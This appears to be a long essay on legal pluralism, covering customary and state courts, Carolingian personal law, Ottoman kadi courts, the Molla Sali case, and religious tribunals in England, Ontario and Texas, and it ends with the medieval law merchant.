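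The widow who sues for 80 percent still does better than the one who settles for 30. Radical reform does harm only in a more complicated version of the model, where some commoners can leave more easily than others. In that version, those with the best prospects go to court, and custom improves somewhat for everyone else. But a moderate law can sometimes help commoners as a group more than a radical one, probably because each departure makes village life worth less to those who stay.

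The evidence for the magnet effect consists of case studies. Morocco's 2004 Family Code let a wife start a divorce without proving ill-treatment. When Chaara visited the Berber village of Tassali in 2008, most household heads had stopped forcing their daughters to marry men the parents had chosen, and they treated their wives more gently for fear of divorce. In the Senegal River valley, women once did not claim their share of land under Islamic law because they relied on male relatives to take them in after a divorce. As more women went to school or found work outside farming, they had less reason to fear exclusion, and families began to compensate them for the land they did not inherit. *Formal Law as a Magnet to Reform Custom* (2012), the published version of the argument, adds a detailed study of Ghana's law on inheritance without a will.

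An empty court may mean that the law works without anyone using it, or that it doesn't work at all. Côte d'Ivoire and Gabon banned bride price, and people went on paying it. Gabon even changed its law to fit custom. Husbands kept breaking the promises of monogamy in their marriage contracts, so in 1989 the state let couples withdraw them. To tell whether a law is working, researchers would have to compare customary rulings before and after a reform. In Morocco and Senegal, schooling or migration may also have changed how families behaved.

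### The case for leaving some conflict in place

The widow gained because two bodies could hear her case and neither could stop the other from hearing it. Paul Berman makes a much broader argument for overlap in *Global Legal Pluralism* (2007). In his view, if one set of rules replaces all the others, it will probably be the set that powerful people prefer. Several legal orders can also try different solutions to the same problem, and people who have to live with each other's laws may become more tolerant of each other.

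Berman therefore wants procedures that manage conflict without ending it. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, allows governments a "margin of appreciation", room to apply a right in their own way, which is wider where European countries disagree. In a 1997 case about the parental rights of transgender people, the court found no common European standard and left Britain a wide margin. Germany's constitutional court holds that German judges must take the European court's rulings into account but must disregard any that contradict the German constitution, though clashes between the two courts are rare.

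Canada lets a legislature keep a law in force for five years after a court strikes it down. When Berman wrote, no legislature outside Quebec had used this power to override a court. He suggests judges and politicians may have learned to accommodate each other, though he also cites an account in which successive prime ministers simply disowned the power.

Berman thinks a judge may refuse to recognize a religious practice or a foreign ruling that offends basic values, but should treat this as unusual and give strong reasons. He takes this from Cover's idea that judges kill law, and wants them to know when they are doing it. He hopes that such procedures will turn "enemies" into "adversaries", who still fight but do so within shared institutions. He borrows this distinction from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe.

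Berman admits that the procedures can help only if people accept them, and that some will reject them as too liberal. I think this seriously limits his argument. The German, Canadian and European judges already belonged to a common system when they disagreed, but the Afghan government and the Taliban did not, so a margin of appreciation would not have helped them.

His argument is compatible with Hadfield and Weingast's case for a single final authority if people know which ruling holds for now. Daniel's neighbours need one answer this week to act together, but judges can keep arguing for years about what the answer should be in later cases.

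### Four conditions for stable coexistence

Two countries, a model and a handful of village cases can't establish what coexistence always requires. They do suggest four conditions that are worth checking against longer histories:

1. People agree on who decides what.
2. The wider society has minimum rules, and somebody outside the group can overturn decisions that break them.
3. People can leave a forum or a community at a cost they can bear.
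4. The group can apply sanctions itself.

When a law divides cases between state and customary authorities, their agreement matters more than the law's wording. The Afghan bill set out in detail which cases the jirgas could hear, but the people who ran the jirgas had no part in it. Timor-Leste's simpler division held because the chiefs largely respected it.

The second condition does more to protect members than to keep the peace. Timor-Leste was fairly stable even though its councils ignored the law on domestic violence. But weak protection can also wreck an agreement about who decides what, as when Afghan officials opposed the bill on human rights grounds. The value of outside review also depends on the reviewers. *Does bride price harm women?* (2024) reports that in countries where village courts apply custom, state courts can overturn rulings that discriminate against women, but judges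 do not always consider gender when they hear such cases.

Exit helped the Fulani herder directly and the widow without her having to use it, but it isn't the only protection. *Customary Legal Empowerment in Namibia and Ghana?* (2018) argues that vulnerable people most need a place in the forums where communities define and negotiate their customs. That would help people who can't leave.

A group that can't apply sanctions can only give advice unless the state enforces its decisions, and the state can then set the terms. The usual sanction is shunning, which also makes it hard to leave, so the third and fourth conditions conflict. If being shunned were as bad for the widow as losing 50 percent of the field, rather than 20, she would accept a ruling from the chief that gave her none of it. If being shunned did her no harm, she would insist on 50 percent, the chief would refuse, and she would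 take her case to the state court.

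## What happened where each person carried their own law?

The widow who could go to the chief or to a state court had two forums, but each applied one law to everybody in the village. Under personal law, the law depends on a person's descent or religion, wherever that person is. It is the closest historical parallel to an AI advisor that follows its user's own rules from one dispute to the next.

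### Five men with no law in common

Around 820, Agobard, the archbishop of Lyon, complained about personal law to the emperor Louis the Pious, Charlemagne's son. The Carolingian empire had grown by conquest, and the Franks, Burgundians, Romans, Lombards and others within it had kept their own laws. Agobard writes in the *Book against the law of Gundobad*, which Courtney Booker translated in 2015, that laws could differ within a single house, and that five men might sit together, each under a different law.

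His practical complaint was about witnesses in cases against the few people who still lived under the law of Gundobad, a Burgundian king who had died three centuries earlier. If one of the five men took such a person to court, the court would not accept testimony from his friends, even if they had seen everything. A man under that law could commit an offence in a crowded market and then clear himself by swearing an oath.

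Gundobad had authorized trial by combat in 502 because he knew that people lied under oath. By Agobard's account, even old and sick men ended up fighting over trivial things, such as a donkey or a mill. The winner kept the property because people believed that God would side with whoever was in the right. Agobard spends most of the book trying to refute that belief from the Bible.

Agobard was an advocate, and he thought Gundobad a heretic. He names no particular duel of his own time and admits that very few people lived under Gundobad's law, so the harm may have been rare. He would have liked everyone to live under one law but thought this might be humanly impossible. He asked the emperor only to move Gundobad's people to Frankish law to end the duels.

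### How personal the law really was

In 517 Gundobad's son Sigismund issued a law book with rules for cases between Burgundians and Romans. Its opening decree, which appears in the Ames Foundation's *Class Outline — Lecture 4* (2024), a handout for a Harvard course, required judges to apply the king's laws to those cases and Roman law to cases between Romans. A Roman count and a Burgundian count had to decide cases together, and judges had to refer any case the laws did not cover to the king. This was weak pluralism in Griffiths's sense, because one set of courts applied two sets of rules.

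Those rules could differ greatly. Under the Roman text, a wife could leave her husband if she proved that he was a murderer, a poisoner or a violator of graves. The Burgundian text ordered that a wife who left her husband be smothered in mud. But other rules were becoming more alike. The Burgundian text replaced its people's old rule on deaths caused by animals with one close to the Roman rule. The handout suggests that provincial Roman lawyers working for the Burgundians wrote it.

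In *Burgundian Law-Making, 451-534*, Wood (2017) doubts that the law book was ever the law of one people. Its title mentions no people, and many of its clauses applied to all the ruler's subjects. Even the clauses for non-Romans covered Alans, Goths and other followers of the ruler as well as Burgundians. Wood also argues that Agobard's "law of Gundobad" was a single clause, the one on trial by combat. If so, Agobard's neighbours may have shared much more law than his example of the five men suggests. But Wood's evidence comes from three centuries before Agobard, so it can't settle how much law they shared.

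Territorial law, which applies to everyone in a place, gradually replaced personal law. In 864 Louis's son Charles the Bald issued an edict with separate provisions for the regions where judges used Roman law, so the law applied there already depended on place rather than descent. In parts of Italy, people making deeds still declared which people's law they lived by for about another two centuries. Migration and intermarriage probably made descent harder to establish. By the twelfth century, local custom governed most private dealings in much of Western Europe. Neighbouring villages could still have different customs, but people in the same village, who had to respond together when somebody cheated, now usually shared the same one.

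### Choice of law in the Ottoman Empire

In the Ottoman Empire, Christians and Jews could take a civil dispute among themselves to their own religious court or to an Islamic court, where a judge called a kadi applied Islamic law. Muslims had to live by Islamic law. Kadis also heard criminal cases and nearly every dispute that involved a Muslim. Kuran (2004), in *The Economic Ascent of the Middle East's Religious Minorities*, argues that this unequal choice made the communities' laws more alike for centuries and then, when European law became available, caused their economic fortunes to diverge.

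The laws grew alike because a non-Muslim could switch to the court of the kadi, the Islamic judge, after a dispute had begun. If two Jewish merchants formed a partnership under Jewish law, the one who was unhappy with the result could go to the kadi without asking the other. A contract made before the kadi was safer, since nobody could take it to their own community's religious court unless all the parties agreed.

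Inheritance shows how strongly people could be drawn to Islamic courts. Suppose a Jewish father dies without a will and leaves 900 silver coins to two sons and a daughter, with no other heirs. Under traditional Jewish law, the elder son gets 600, the younger gets 300, and the daughter is only supported until she marries or comes of age. Under Islamic law, a daughter gets half a son's share, so each son would get 360 and the daughter 180. She and her younger brother would both get more in an Islamic court, and either of them could go there alone.

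Many families therefore gave their daughters something to keep them from going to the kadi, and their own religious courts often went along. This is the magnet effect that Aldashev and colleagues described, with the kadi in place of the state court. Rabbis and bishops resisted by excommunicating people, which shut them out of weddings, funerals and worship. In the sixteenth century, Bulgarian bishops asked Istanbul to stop local kadis from serving Christians. But kadis rarely turned anyone away. Kuran cites the historian Najwa Al-Qattan, who found no mention of non-Muslim courts in the Islamic court registers of Damascus from 1775 to 1860. In the early eighteenth century, all the religious groups were still forming partnerships under Islamic rules.

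European law then became useful to local merchants because banks, insurers and large, long-lived firms could not easily operate under Islamic law. European consuls began selling their protection to local Christians and Jews, and a protected merchant could use a consular court as long as no Muslim was a party. By the end of the eighteenth century, Austria alone was protecting 200,000 Ottoman subjects, few of whom had ever been to Austria. Consuls seldom accepted Muslims because they feared angering religious authorities and rulers.

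Between 1779 and 1781, Muslims were 64 percent of the Ottoman subjects shipping goods from Istanbul and about 58 percent of the city's population. In 1912 they were 81 percent of the empire's population but 15 percent of the 18,063 leading traders named in Ottoman yearbooks. The two counts measure different things, but the change is too large to result only from that difference.

It is harder to show that law caused the merchants' success. Protection also cut a merchant's import tax from 10 percent to 3 percent and brought European contacts. Kuran points out that Christian merchants did well in Aleppo, which had consuls, and had little success in Damascus, which had none until well into the nineteenth century. That comparison supports the importance of consuls, but consuls brought both the courts and the tax cut, so it can't show which one mattered. In *Is Middle East's Economic Descent a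 Legal or Political Failure?*, Malik disputes Kuran's wider thesis, arguing that nobody can trace the effects of Islamic law without looking at who enforced it and what rulers wanted.

### Who won in the Istanbul courts

A common court for mixed disputes helps only if both sides can expect a hearing. Kuran and Lustig's *Judicial Biases in Ottoman Istanbul* (2012) draws on 2,282 commercial trials from two of the city's Islamic courts between 1602 and 1697. Plaintiffs in the four most common pairings fared as follows.

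| Plaintiff | Defendant | Trials | Plaintiff won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | Muslim | 1,413 | 59.0% |
| Christian | Christian | 377 | 59.4% |
| Muslim | Christian | 224 | 57.6% |
| Christian | Muslim | 96 | 71.9% |

Christians who sued Muslims won most often, which Kuran and Lustig read as a sign of bias against Christians. Christians who expected unfair treatment would settle weak claims and go to court only with strong ones, so the cases they brought to the kadi were unusually good. Studies of American patent trials found the same pattern among foreign firms suing American ones.

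Christians had reason to expect unfair treatment, because all the judges were Muslims and non-Muslims could not testify against Muslims. Agobard had complained of a similar bar on testimony, but this one applied only to non-Muslims. None of the 741 witnesses called in trials between Muslims was a Christian or a Jew. Even when Christians sued each other, 57 percent of the witnesses were Muslims.

Kuran and Lustig also point out that Muslims sued Christians more than twice as often as Christians sued Muslims. This is weaker evidence because about two thirds of the trials between the two groups were over debts, and Muslims were usually the lenders, who do most of the suing. Without the debt cases, Muslims sued Christians roughly 66 times and Christians sued Muslims roughly 45 times. Among the debt cases alone, the two groups' success rates did not differ reliably, so the argument that Christians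 avoided the courts depends heavily on a small number of other trials.

Written contracts reduced the problem. Plaintiffs won 60 percent of the time when neither side had a document, 84 percent when only the plaintiff had one, and 7 percent when only the defendant did. Once Kuran and Lustig allowed for documents, the defendant's religion no longer made a statistically significant difference. But registering a contract cost a skilled worker one to three days' pay, and a Christian who made a contract with a Muslim needed Muslim witnesses. Documents appeared in only 15 percent of the trials.

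The courts' bias also made borrowing more expensive for the people it favoured. The Economic History Society's *The Financial Power of the Powerless* (2018) describes research by Kuran and Jared Rubin which found that men, Muslims and other privileged borrowers in Istanbul paid more for credit. Lenders charged them for the risk that the courts would let them off.

### A Greek widow and her husband's law

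Part of the Ottoman arrangement survived in Western Thrace, in north-east Greece, where muftis, Muslim religious officials, decided family and inheritance matters for the Muslim minority. In February 2008 Mustafa Molla Sali, a member of that minority, had a notary draw up an ordinary Greek will leaving everything to his wife, Chatitze. After his death his two sisters claimed three quarters of the estate. They argued that the will was invalid because treaties signed after the First World War put a Muslim's inheritance under Islamic law.

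Tsavousoglou (2019), a lawyer writing on the blog Strasbourg Observers, reports that two Greek courts upheld Molla Sali's will, reasoning that a Muslim citizen could choose the same kind of will as anybody else. The country's highest civil court held instead that Islamic law applied because Molla Sali was a Muslim. His widow took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, where the government argued that it was protecting a minority.

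In December 2018 the European judges ruled unanimously for the widow. They held that a state need not create a special legal regime for religious communities, but must not discriminate in applying one if it does. They also held that nobody can be forced to accept special treatment as a member of a minority, and that denying members the ordinary law violates their right to decide how they identify themselves. According to ECHRCaseLaw's *Sharia and its application*, a further judgment in June 2020, twelve years after her husband's death, gave Greece a year to restore her ownership.

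Tsavousoglou agrees with the result but thinks the judges blamed Islamic law too quickly. No Greek statute stopped Muslims from choosing between civil and Islamic law, and members of the minority were increasingly marrying in civil ceremonies and making civil wills. But they could not switch once one system applied to a matter, for example after a religious marriage. He attributes the damage to vague legislation and the high court's reading of it. The conflicting judgments in the widow's case support his view.

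Greece changed its law before the European judges ruled. *Law 4511* (2018) makes the Civil Code the default for everyone. A mufti may hear a case only if both parties ask; otherwise the dispute goes to the civil courts. Inheritance follows Islamic law only if the person has declared this before a notary, and the person can withdraw the declaration at any time. But once the parties have submitted a dispute to the mufti, their choice is final, which prevents the opportunistic switching that made Ottoman partnerships insecure.

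### Which of the four conditions held

The Burgundian kingdom had a clear rule about who decided what, since everyone used the same courts and the king's law covered mixed cases. In Agobard's time, there was still a ruler above all the peoples, but there was no ban on judicial duels, the minimum rule Agobard wanted. People had little ability to leave their own law, because his plan for moving them to another depended on the emperor. The peoples themselves could impose few sanctions, since royal officials ran the courts.

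The Ottoman division of cases was clear for crimes and for disputes with Muslims, but much less settled for disputes among non-Muslims, whose leaders resented cases going to the kadi. The kadi gave a Jewish daughter some outside protection, but only an appeal to the sultan could correct the kadi, and few people could manage one. Christians and Jews could leave their own courts, but they risked excommunication, their community's main sanction. Muslims had no comparable exit, and appearing before another faith's court could expose them to a charge of apostasy.

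In Thrace before 2018, Greek courts disagreed about which law governed a Muslim's will. Outside review eventually worked, but Molla Sali could not opt out of his group's law even by making his will before a notary. State courts applied that law in his sisters' favor, so the sisters did not need community pressure to enforce it. The new statute largely settles which authority decides which matters and gives each person a legal way out. It does less for a woman whose relatives would shun her for refusing to go to the mufti.

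## How do religious tribunals coexist with state courts?

Jewish and Islamic tribunals in Britain and North America mostly need both parties' consent, as Greek muftis have since 2018. Unlike the Ottoman kadi, a rabbinical court in New York cannot make anyone attend. If Daniel wants one to decide who pays for the oil on his garage floor, he first needs Yusuf to sign an arbitration agreement.

### What the tribunals do, and who enforces it

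A beth din is a panel of rabbis, normally three, who decide questions of Jewish law. According to the Home Office's *The independent review into the application of sharia law* (2018), the one in London hears lawsuits, oversees divorces and conversions, and supervises kosher slaughter. A sharia council is a voluntary local association of scholars whom Muslims in the area regard as qualified to advise on Islamic law, mainly on marriage and divorce. Most councils serve Sunni Muslims. Shia couples seeking a divorce go to an ayatollah or someone an ayatollah has authorized.

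State courts enforce some religious tribunals' decisions and ignore others. Suppose two kosher caterers sign an arbitration agreement and a rabbinical court awards one of them $20,000. A state court will normally turn that award into a judgment, and its officers can then seize the loser's assets. England's Muslim Arbitration Tribunal, which is separate from the sharia councils, offers the same kind of arbitration for business disputes. Judges make the final decision about children, whatever the parents have agreed. The state gives no help with a religious divorce, which works only if the couple, their relatives and any later spouse believe in it.

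A beth din also has its own sanction for anyone who ignores its summons. It can issue a *siruv*, a public notice of contempt, and congregations may then shun that person. Diamond dealers' tribunals have long relied on similar pressure.

### England: women who need a religious divorce

In May 2016 the Home Secretary, Theresa May, asked Mona Siddiqui, a professor of Islamic studies, to find out whether sharia councils were breaking English law. Siddiqui's panel included two family lawyers and a retired High Court judge. Estimates of the number of councils ran from 30 to 85, and the panel found ten with a website.

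More than 90 percent of the people using the councils were women seeking an Islamic divorce. The rules of divorce explain most of this. A husband can end the marriage himself by declaring a *talaq*, so he has little reason to go to a council. Unless her marriage contract gives her the same right, a wife needs either a *khula*, which requires her husband's consent, or a *faskh*, which a Muslim jurist can grant against his will. The figure is therefore weak evidence of whether Muslim women prefer religious justice to the state's.

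Some of these women already had a civil divorce but did not feel free to remarry without a religious one, or knew that their families would not accept it. Others could not get a civil divorce because they had held only an Islamic ceremony and the state had never regarded them as married. The councils charged between £100 and £900, usually less than the cost of a civil divorce. The panel heard that councils had multiplied over the previous ten years, partly because the government had cut legal aid for divorce.

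Every council the panel visited admitted that discrimination against women happened in some councils. Women almost always got their divorce eventually, but some waited a long time or had to give up money and gifts to get their husband's consent. One council asked a victim of forced marriage to attend with her family. But some councils reported violence to the police, and most granted a religious divorce as a formality to a woman who already had a civil one.

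The panel had stronger evidence on why women went to the councils than on how the councils treated them. It heard from only eight women who had used a council, watched no hearings, and found that women with bad experiences rarely wanted to talk. Several women's rights groups boycotted the inquiry. They objected to the two imams who advised the panel and to terms of reference that asked for examples of good practice, because they believed the mere existence of religious family tribunals denied women equality before the law.

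The panel made three main proposals. Anyone who conducted an Islamic wedding would face a penalty if the couple did not also marry under civil law. Public campaigns would tell Muslim women about their civil rights. The state would set up a body of council members and family lawyers to write a code of practice and check that councils followed it. Among other things, the code would have stopped people from shopping for a favourable council.

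The councils could not do this on their own, because Sunni mosques are independent of one another. Some had tried to form a national board in 2009, but it hardly ever met. The councils lacked a final authority to settle doubtful cases, which Hadfield and Weingast think a common standard needs. Two councils could therefore interpret Islamic law differently and give different answers to women in the same position.

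One panel member opposed the new body, arguing that state supervision would make the councils look like an official part of the legal system. The majority recognized this risk but thought leaving the councils alone was worse. The majority also rejected a ban, since anyone can start a council in a living room and women would still need divorces.

Amber Rudd (2018), May's successor, published the report that February. The government agreed with the dissenter and refused to create the body. The refusal avoided giving the councils official approval but left women who used them without the one reform meant to help in the short term.

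### Ontario: one law for everybody

Ontario, by contrast, tried to remove religious law from family arbitration. In 2003 the Islamic Institute of Civil Justice, a small private group, announced a plan to arbitrate disputes under Islamic law. The plan needed no new legislation. Ontario's Arbitration Act already let people choose the law that would govern their arbitration, and Jewish tribunals had been using it (National Association of Women and the Law [NAWL], 2005).

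The province asked Marion Boyd, a former attorney general and former minister for women's issues, to investigate. In *Dispute Resolution in Family Law*, Boyd (2004) concluded that religious arbitration should continue with better safeguards. She argued that people were already settling family disputes by religious rules in private, and that the Arbitration Act made some of this visible. In response to the fear that Muslims wanted a separate political identity, she pointed out that other faiths had used arbitration for years without moving toward one.

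Boyd's 46 recommendations dealt mostly with consent. If a woman signed a marriage contract at 24 that sent any future dispute to an Islamic arbitrator, the clause would not bind her at 40 unless she confirmed it in writing once the dispute had begun. She would receive a statement explaining her rights under that form of religious law, and a lawyer would advise her unless she expressly declined. The arbitrator would have to ask her about violence without her husband present. A court could set aside an award that harmed the children or resulted from an unfair process.

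Arbitrators would also have had to send the government an anonymous summary of every decision, which anyone studying the system could have requested. The summaries would have helped outsiders see how arbitrators usually decide, which they otherwise cannot do with private tribunals, religious or secular.

Opponents still doubted that a woman whose family and friends expected her to use the tribunal could refuse, whatever form she signed. In September 2005 the premier, Dalton McGuinty, rejected Boyd's main conclusion and promised "one law for all Ontarians". A 2006 statute made family arbitration binding only if the arbitrator applied Canadian law. It also adopted versions of some of Boyd's safeguards, such as legal advice and a ban on agreements to arbitrate made before a dispute arose.

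Jewish tribunals lost their power to make binding family awards at the same time. Religious bodies could still give advice, grant religious divorces and arbitrate business disputes. The statute stopped courts from enforcing religious family rulings, but people could still obey them. Boyd's argument about visibility applies to those people, because a ruling that nobody takes to court leaves no court record.

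### The United States: enforceable awards and a fight in Texas

The caseload of the Beth Din of America, an Orthodox court in New York, doubled within ten years, according to *Arbitrating God*. American judges treat its awards like other arbitration awards. Under the Federal Arbitration Act and similar state laws, they can reject one because of fraud, a biased arbitrator, a refusal to hear relevant evidence, or a ruling on an issue the parties never submitted. Judges do not check whether the rabbis understood Jewish law, and the Constitution bars them from settling religious doctrine.

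Courts scrutinize family cases more closely. Salma Mariam Ayad and Ayad Hashim Latif married in Texas in 2008 and signed an agreement to settle any marital conflict before a panel applying Islamic law. Ayad later said the agreement had been in a stack of papers under the marriage contract, and that she learned its contents only in 2020, when the marriage was failing. She sued for divorce, and the trial judge sent the couple to arbitration, believing the law required it.

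In September 2022 the Supreme Court of Texas overruled the trial judge in *In re Mariam Ayad* because Texas family law requires a judge to decide whether a contract containing an arbitration clause is valid before any arbitration starts. Normally the arbitrator decides this. The justices did not decide whether Ayad's agreement was valid. After the arbitration, a court can reject an award that is bad for the child, and it can refuse to enforce an award based on foreign law if enforcing it would violate constitutional rights or public policy.

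In 2010 Oklahoma voters approved a ban on Islamic law in the state's courts, which a federal court later struck down. Legislators in more than thirty states introduced similar bills. In 2011 a Florida judge ordered the use of Islamic law in a dispute over the leadership of a Tampa mosque and then had to defend the decision publicly, according to press reports that Helfand (2015) cites.

The latest dispute concerns the Islamic Tribunal in Dallas. In a November 2025 letter to prosecutors and sheriffs, Texas governor Greg Abbott (2025) accused it of posing as a real court. He quoted its charter, in which the tribunal claimed that it could settle any dispute among Muslims in the country "under the approval of the Texas Judicial system". Abbott accepted that a church or beth din may discipline its own members, but said that replacing state courts in ordinary legal disputes is different. He asked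 for a criminal investigation.

Impersonating a court is a crime in Texas, and the charter's wording gave Abbott's accusation some basis. But his distinction between discipline and ordinary disputes does not match American law, which lets any two people take a business dispute to a rabbi or an imam and will enforce the result. The Dallas Observer's *Abbott Alerts Dallas Officials Of A Muslim Tribunal Everyone Already Knew About* quotes the tribunal describing its service as mediation and "non-binding arbitration", although the law would also allow it to offer binding arbitration.

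In January 2026, Texas Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick asked a state Senate committee for ways to keep out "secondary judicial systems" (*2026 Interim Legislative Charges*). The Texas branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR-TX) replied in its *Letter of Concern Regarding Texas Senate Interim Charges 2026* (2026) that no religious code has legal force in the state's courts. That is correct, though a religious tribunal's award can acquire legal force if the parties have agreed to be bound by it.

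Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton demanded the tribunal's documents in April 2026. By then the tribunal had changed its website to say that its guidance was voluntary and it issued no binding decisions, according to KERA News' *Paxton probes Dallas Islamic mediation group, accuses it of imposing ‘sharia law’* (2026). In November 2026 Paxton's office dropped a separate lawsuit that sought to ban CAIR from Texas, as Nguyen (2026) reported in the Texas Tribune.

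### When a husband refuses a religious divorce

A Jewish marriage ends when the husband gives his wife a document called a *get* and she accepts it. A sharia council can dissolve a marriage over the husband's objection by granting a *faskh*, but a beth din (rabbinical court) can only press him to give the *get*. Until he does, an observant wife cannot remarry, and any children she has with another man face serious restrictions under Jewish law.

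This lets the husband demand money for the get. Suppose Leah and Avi, an observant couple, own a $400,000 house, and a civil court awards each of them half. Avi says he will give the get if Leah pays him $100,000. If she agrees, she ends up with $100,000 and he ends up with $300,000, instead of the $200,000 each that the court awarded.

If a judge ordered Avi to give the get, it might not free Leah, because Jewish law generally treats a get as invalid if the husband gives it under compulsion. The rabbis ask him to confirm that he is acting freely. Legislators have therefore had to find forms of pressure that the rabbis would tolerate.

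In England, under a 2002 amendment to the Matrimonial Causes Act, a court can refuse to make a civil divorce final until both spouses declare that they have done what Jewish law requires. Avi can still withhold the get, but he cannot remarry under state law while he does. The 2018 panel wanted ministers to extend the provision to Islamic marriages.

Since 1983, New York has required anyone seeking a civil divorce after a religious wedding to swear that they have removed any barrier to the other spouse's remarriage. A 1992 law also lets judges consider such a barrier when dividing property. Some rabbis objected that a man who gives a get (a Jewish bill of divorce) to avoid losing money is not acting freely. Canada's Divorce Act lets a judge disregard the court filings of a spouse who refuses to remove a religious barrier.

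State courts can also enforce some contracts about religious divorce. In *Bruker v. Marcovitz* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld damages of $47,500 against a husband who had agreed, when the couple divorced, to give his wife a get (a Jewish religious divorce) and then withheld it for fifteen years. Orthodox rabbis in America have written a prenuptial agreement under which the husband owes his wife a fixed sum for each day that they live apart without a religious divorce. They describe the payment as support so that it does not count as a penalty for refusing. In *Light v. Light* (2012), a Connecticut judge held that a court could enforce such an agreement, which set the sum at $100 a day.

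These arrangements show two legal orders adjusting to each other. The state applies pressure without issuing orders, and the rabbis have used state contract law to solve a problem that their own law created. But delaying a civil divorce puts no pressure on a man who doesn't want one, and it doesn't help a woman whose marriage the state never recognized.

### Dividing authority, or enforcing agreements

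The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar thinks states should not leave the use of religious tribunals in family cases to private agreement. In *Privatizing Diversity*, Shachar uses the Canadian and English disputes to criticize moving these cases out of public courts. In Shachar's view, women should not have to choose between their rights as citizens and their place in a religious community.

Her alternative, developed in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), divides authority within a single dispute. Marriage rules determine who belongs to the community and whom they may marry, and also who gets the house, the children and the income. Shachar would let the religious body control one of these areas and the state the other, so that neither has a monopoly. Members could also switch from one authority to the other at fixed points if the first failed them. A tribunal that wanted to keep its members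 would then have a reason to treat them better, much as the chief in Aldashev and colleagues' model gives the widow more land to keep her out of court.

Leah's house is the hardest case for this scheme. The beth din had authority over her status and the civil court had authority over the property, yet Avi used her status to obtain a third of the husband's final share of the property. Similarly, the dissenting member of the English panel called it naive to think that sharia councils could deal with the religious side of a divorce and leave everything else untouched. Shachar could answer that the scheme needs a way out when one authority abuses its position, and that the get laws are an attempt to provide one. But those laws work only on some husbands, and a woman who would lose her community by leaving might not use the exit the law gives her.

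Michael Helfand, an American law professor, would rather have courts keep enforcing religious awards and police the abuses. In *Religious Arbitration and the New Multiculturalism* (2011), he treats religious arbitration as a conflict between legal orders and asks when courts should uphold its results. He thinks existing arbitration law is adequate because judges can already refuse to enforce grossly unfair agreements and awards that violate public policy. In *Arbitration's Counter-Narrative* (2015), he adds that lawyers misunderstand why religious people arbitrate. Lawyers usually see arbitration as faster, cheaper litigation with fewer safeguards, but a religious couple or business may choose it because they want a decision under rules both sides believe in.

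Business disputes best support his argument. Suppose a caterer refuses to pay for meat, saying it wasn't kosher by the contract's standard. Helfand and Richman warn in *On Religion and Money* that American judges increasingly refuse to decide disputes with religious content. If a judge won't say whether the meat was kosher and no rabbi can make a binding decision, the supplier can't enforce the contract. Banning religious arbitration would then deprive religious people of a protection everyone else has.

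Helfand's position depends entirely on consent. New York's appeals courts distinguish narrowly between pressure that invalidates consent and pressure that does not. In *Greenberg v. Greenberg* (1997) they held that the threat of a siruv, which can lead to shunning, is not duress, because the person had freely accepted the religious law that provides for it. In *Golding v. Golding* (1992) they set aside an agreement that a wife had signed to obtain her get. Shunning can do more than financial harm, however, so *Greenberg* permits considerable pressure.

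Courts also review an award only when somebody asks them to. The English panel worried about a wife who believes that an award binds her and so never challenges it, which lets it take full effect even if a court would have rejected it. Consent is even weaker when a religious business puts a religious arbitration clause in its contracts with customers. Colombo notes in *A Legal Analysis of Religious Arbitration* that such clauses now bind people who do not share the faith. Helfand's approach seems sound for two caterers with lawyers, but much less so for a wife who has never been told that she can refuse.

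### Parallel societies or one legal system?

The evidence for parallel societies is weakest where people fear them most. Sharia councils in England spend nearly all their time on religious divorce, which no state court offers, and they claim no binding legal authority. Nearly all the disputes in these three cases are between members of the same faith. When Daniel and Yusuf disagree, either can refuse the other's tribunal, and the small claims court remains available.

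Unregistered marriages are the exception. Some couples in England deliberately avoid civil marriage, and others never get round to it. A wife in such a marriage has no right to a civil divorce or to the financial claims that come with one, so the council may be the only body that can settle her status. The danger is less that religious tribunals compete with state courts for cases than that they operate alone, because the state has no part in these marriages.

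In money disputes, a tribunal that wants its awards collected has to follow the procedures that state courts require, and legislatures can change those requirements, as Ontario did. The Dallas tribunal issued no binding awards, yet it changed its public description of itself under threat of investigation. In divorce, religious and state authorities adjust to each other more. English councils accept the civil decree as proof, and American rabbis draft contracts for civil judges to enforce.

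England and Ontario met the first of the four conditions, agreement about who decides what, fairly well, though many English wives misunderstood what a council could do. In Texas, officials and the tribunal disagree about what a religious body may call itself and which disputes it may hear. All three places had minimum rules and courts able to enforce them, but those courts mainly helped people who knew about them and could afford to use them.

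A woman could legally ignore a council's ruling, but doing so was often hard in practice. If she or her family believed that only a religious divorce counted, leaving the council gained her nothing. Tribunals could decide whether a community regarded a woman as free to marry, but their sanctions were fairly weak on other matters. Outside close-knit groups, for example, they could seldom make someone pay a debt without a state court's backing.

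## Did merchants ever run a law of their own?

Medieval merchants are supposed to be the exception. For decades, lawyers and economists have told a story in which traders from all over Europe, who shared no town, ruler or congregation, made their own commercial law, the *lex mercatoria* or law merchant, and enforced it without a state's help. Suppose a cloth dealer from Bruges quarrels with a Florentine spice seller at a fair. In the story, a court of experienced merchants applies customs that both men know from every other fair and decides the case before either has to leave. If the loser doesn't pay, other merchants stop dealing with him.

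*The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis* (Dyble 2025) separates the story of a medieval merchant law into the claims that this law was universal, that it was independent of other legal orders, and that it came from custom. Advocates of international arbitration still cite the story, as do people who want a separate law for the internet. If the story is true, people with little in common once kept a single legal order across a continent mainly by refusing to trade with cheats. Whether such a system could work is a separate question.

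### A judge with no police

The boycott of the parts wholesaler depended on both mechanics seeing every delivery, but long-distance traders could not watch each other that closely. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, model traders who never meet the same partner twice and know nothing about each other's past deals. Everybody cheats, because a cheater's next partner has no reason to treat him differently. If everyone knew everyone's history, a boycott could keep traders honest without a court. The judge whom Milgrom and colleagues add to the model supplies information that makes a boycott possible.

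Before a deal, each trader pays the judge a small fee and asks whether the other has an unpaid judgment. They trade only if both have asked and both records are clean. If one cheats, the other can complain to the judge, who finds out what happened and awards damages. The judge can't make anyone pay, but will tell the next person who asks that the cheat still owes money.

In an invented example, an honest deal earns each side $100, and cheating an honest partner earns $250. Asking the judge costs $20 and complaining costs $60. A cheat far from home has to sell goods cheaply to raise cash, so every dollar of damages costs him $1.50. The discount factor from one deal to the next is 0.9.

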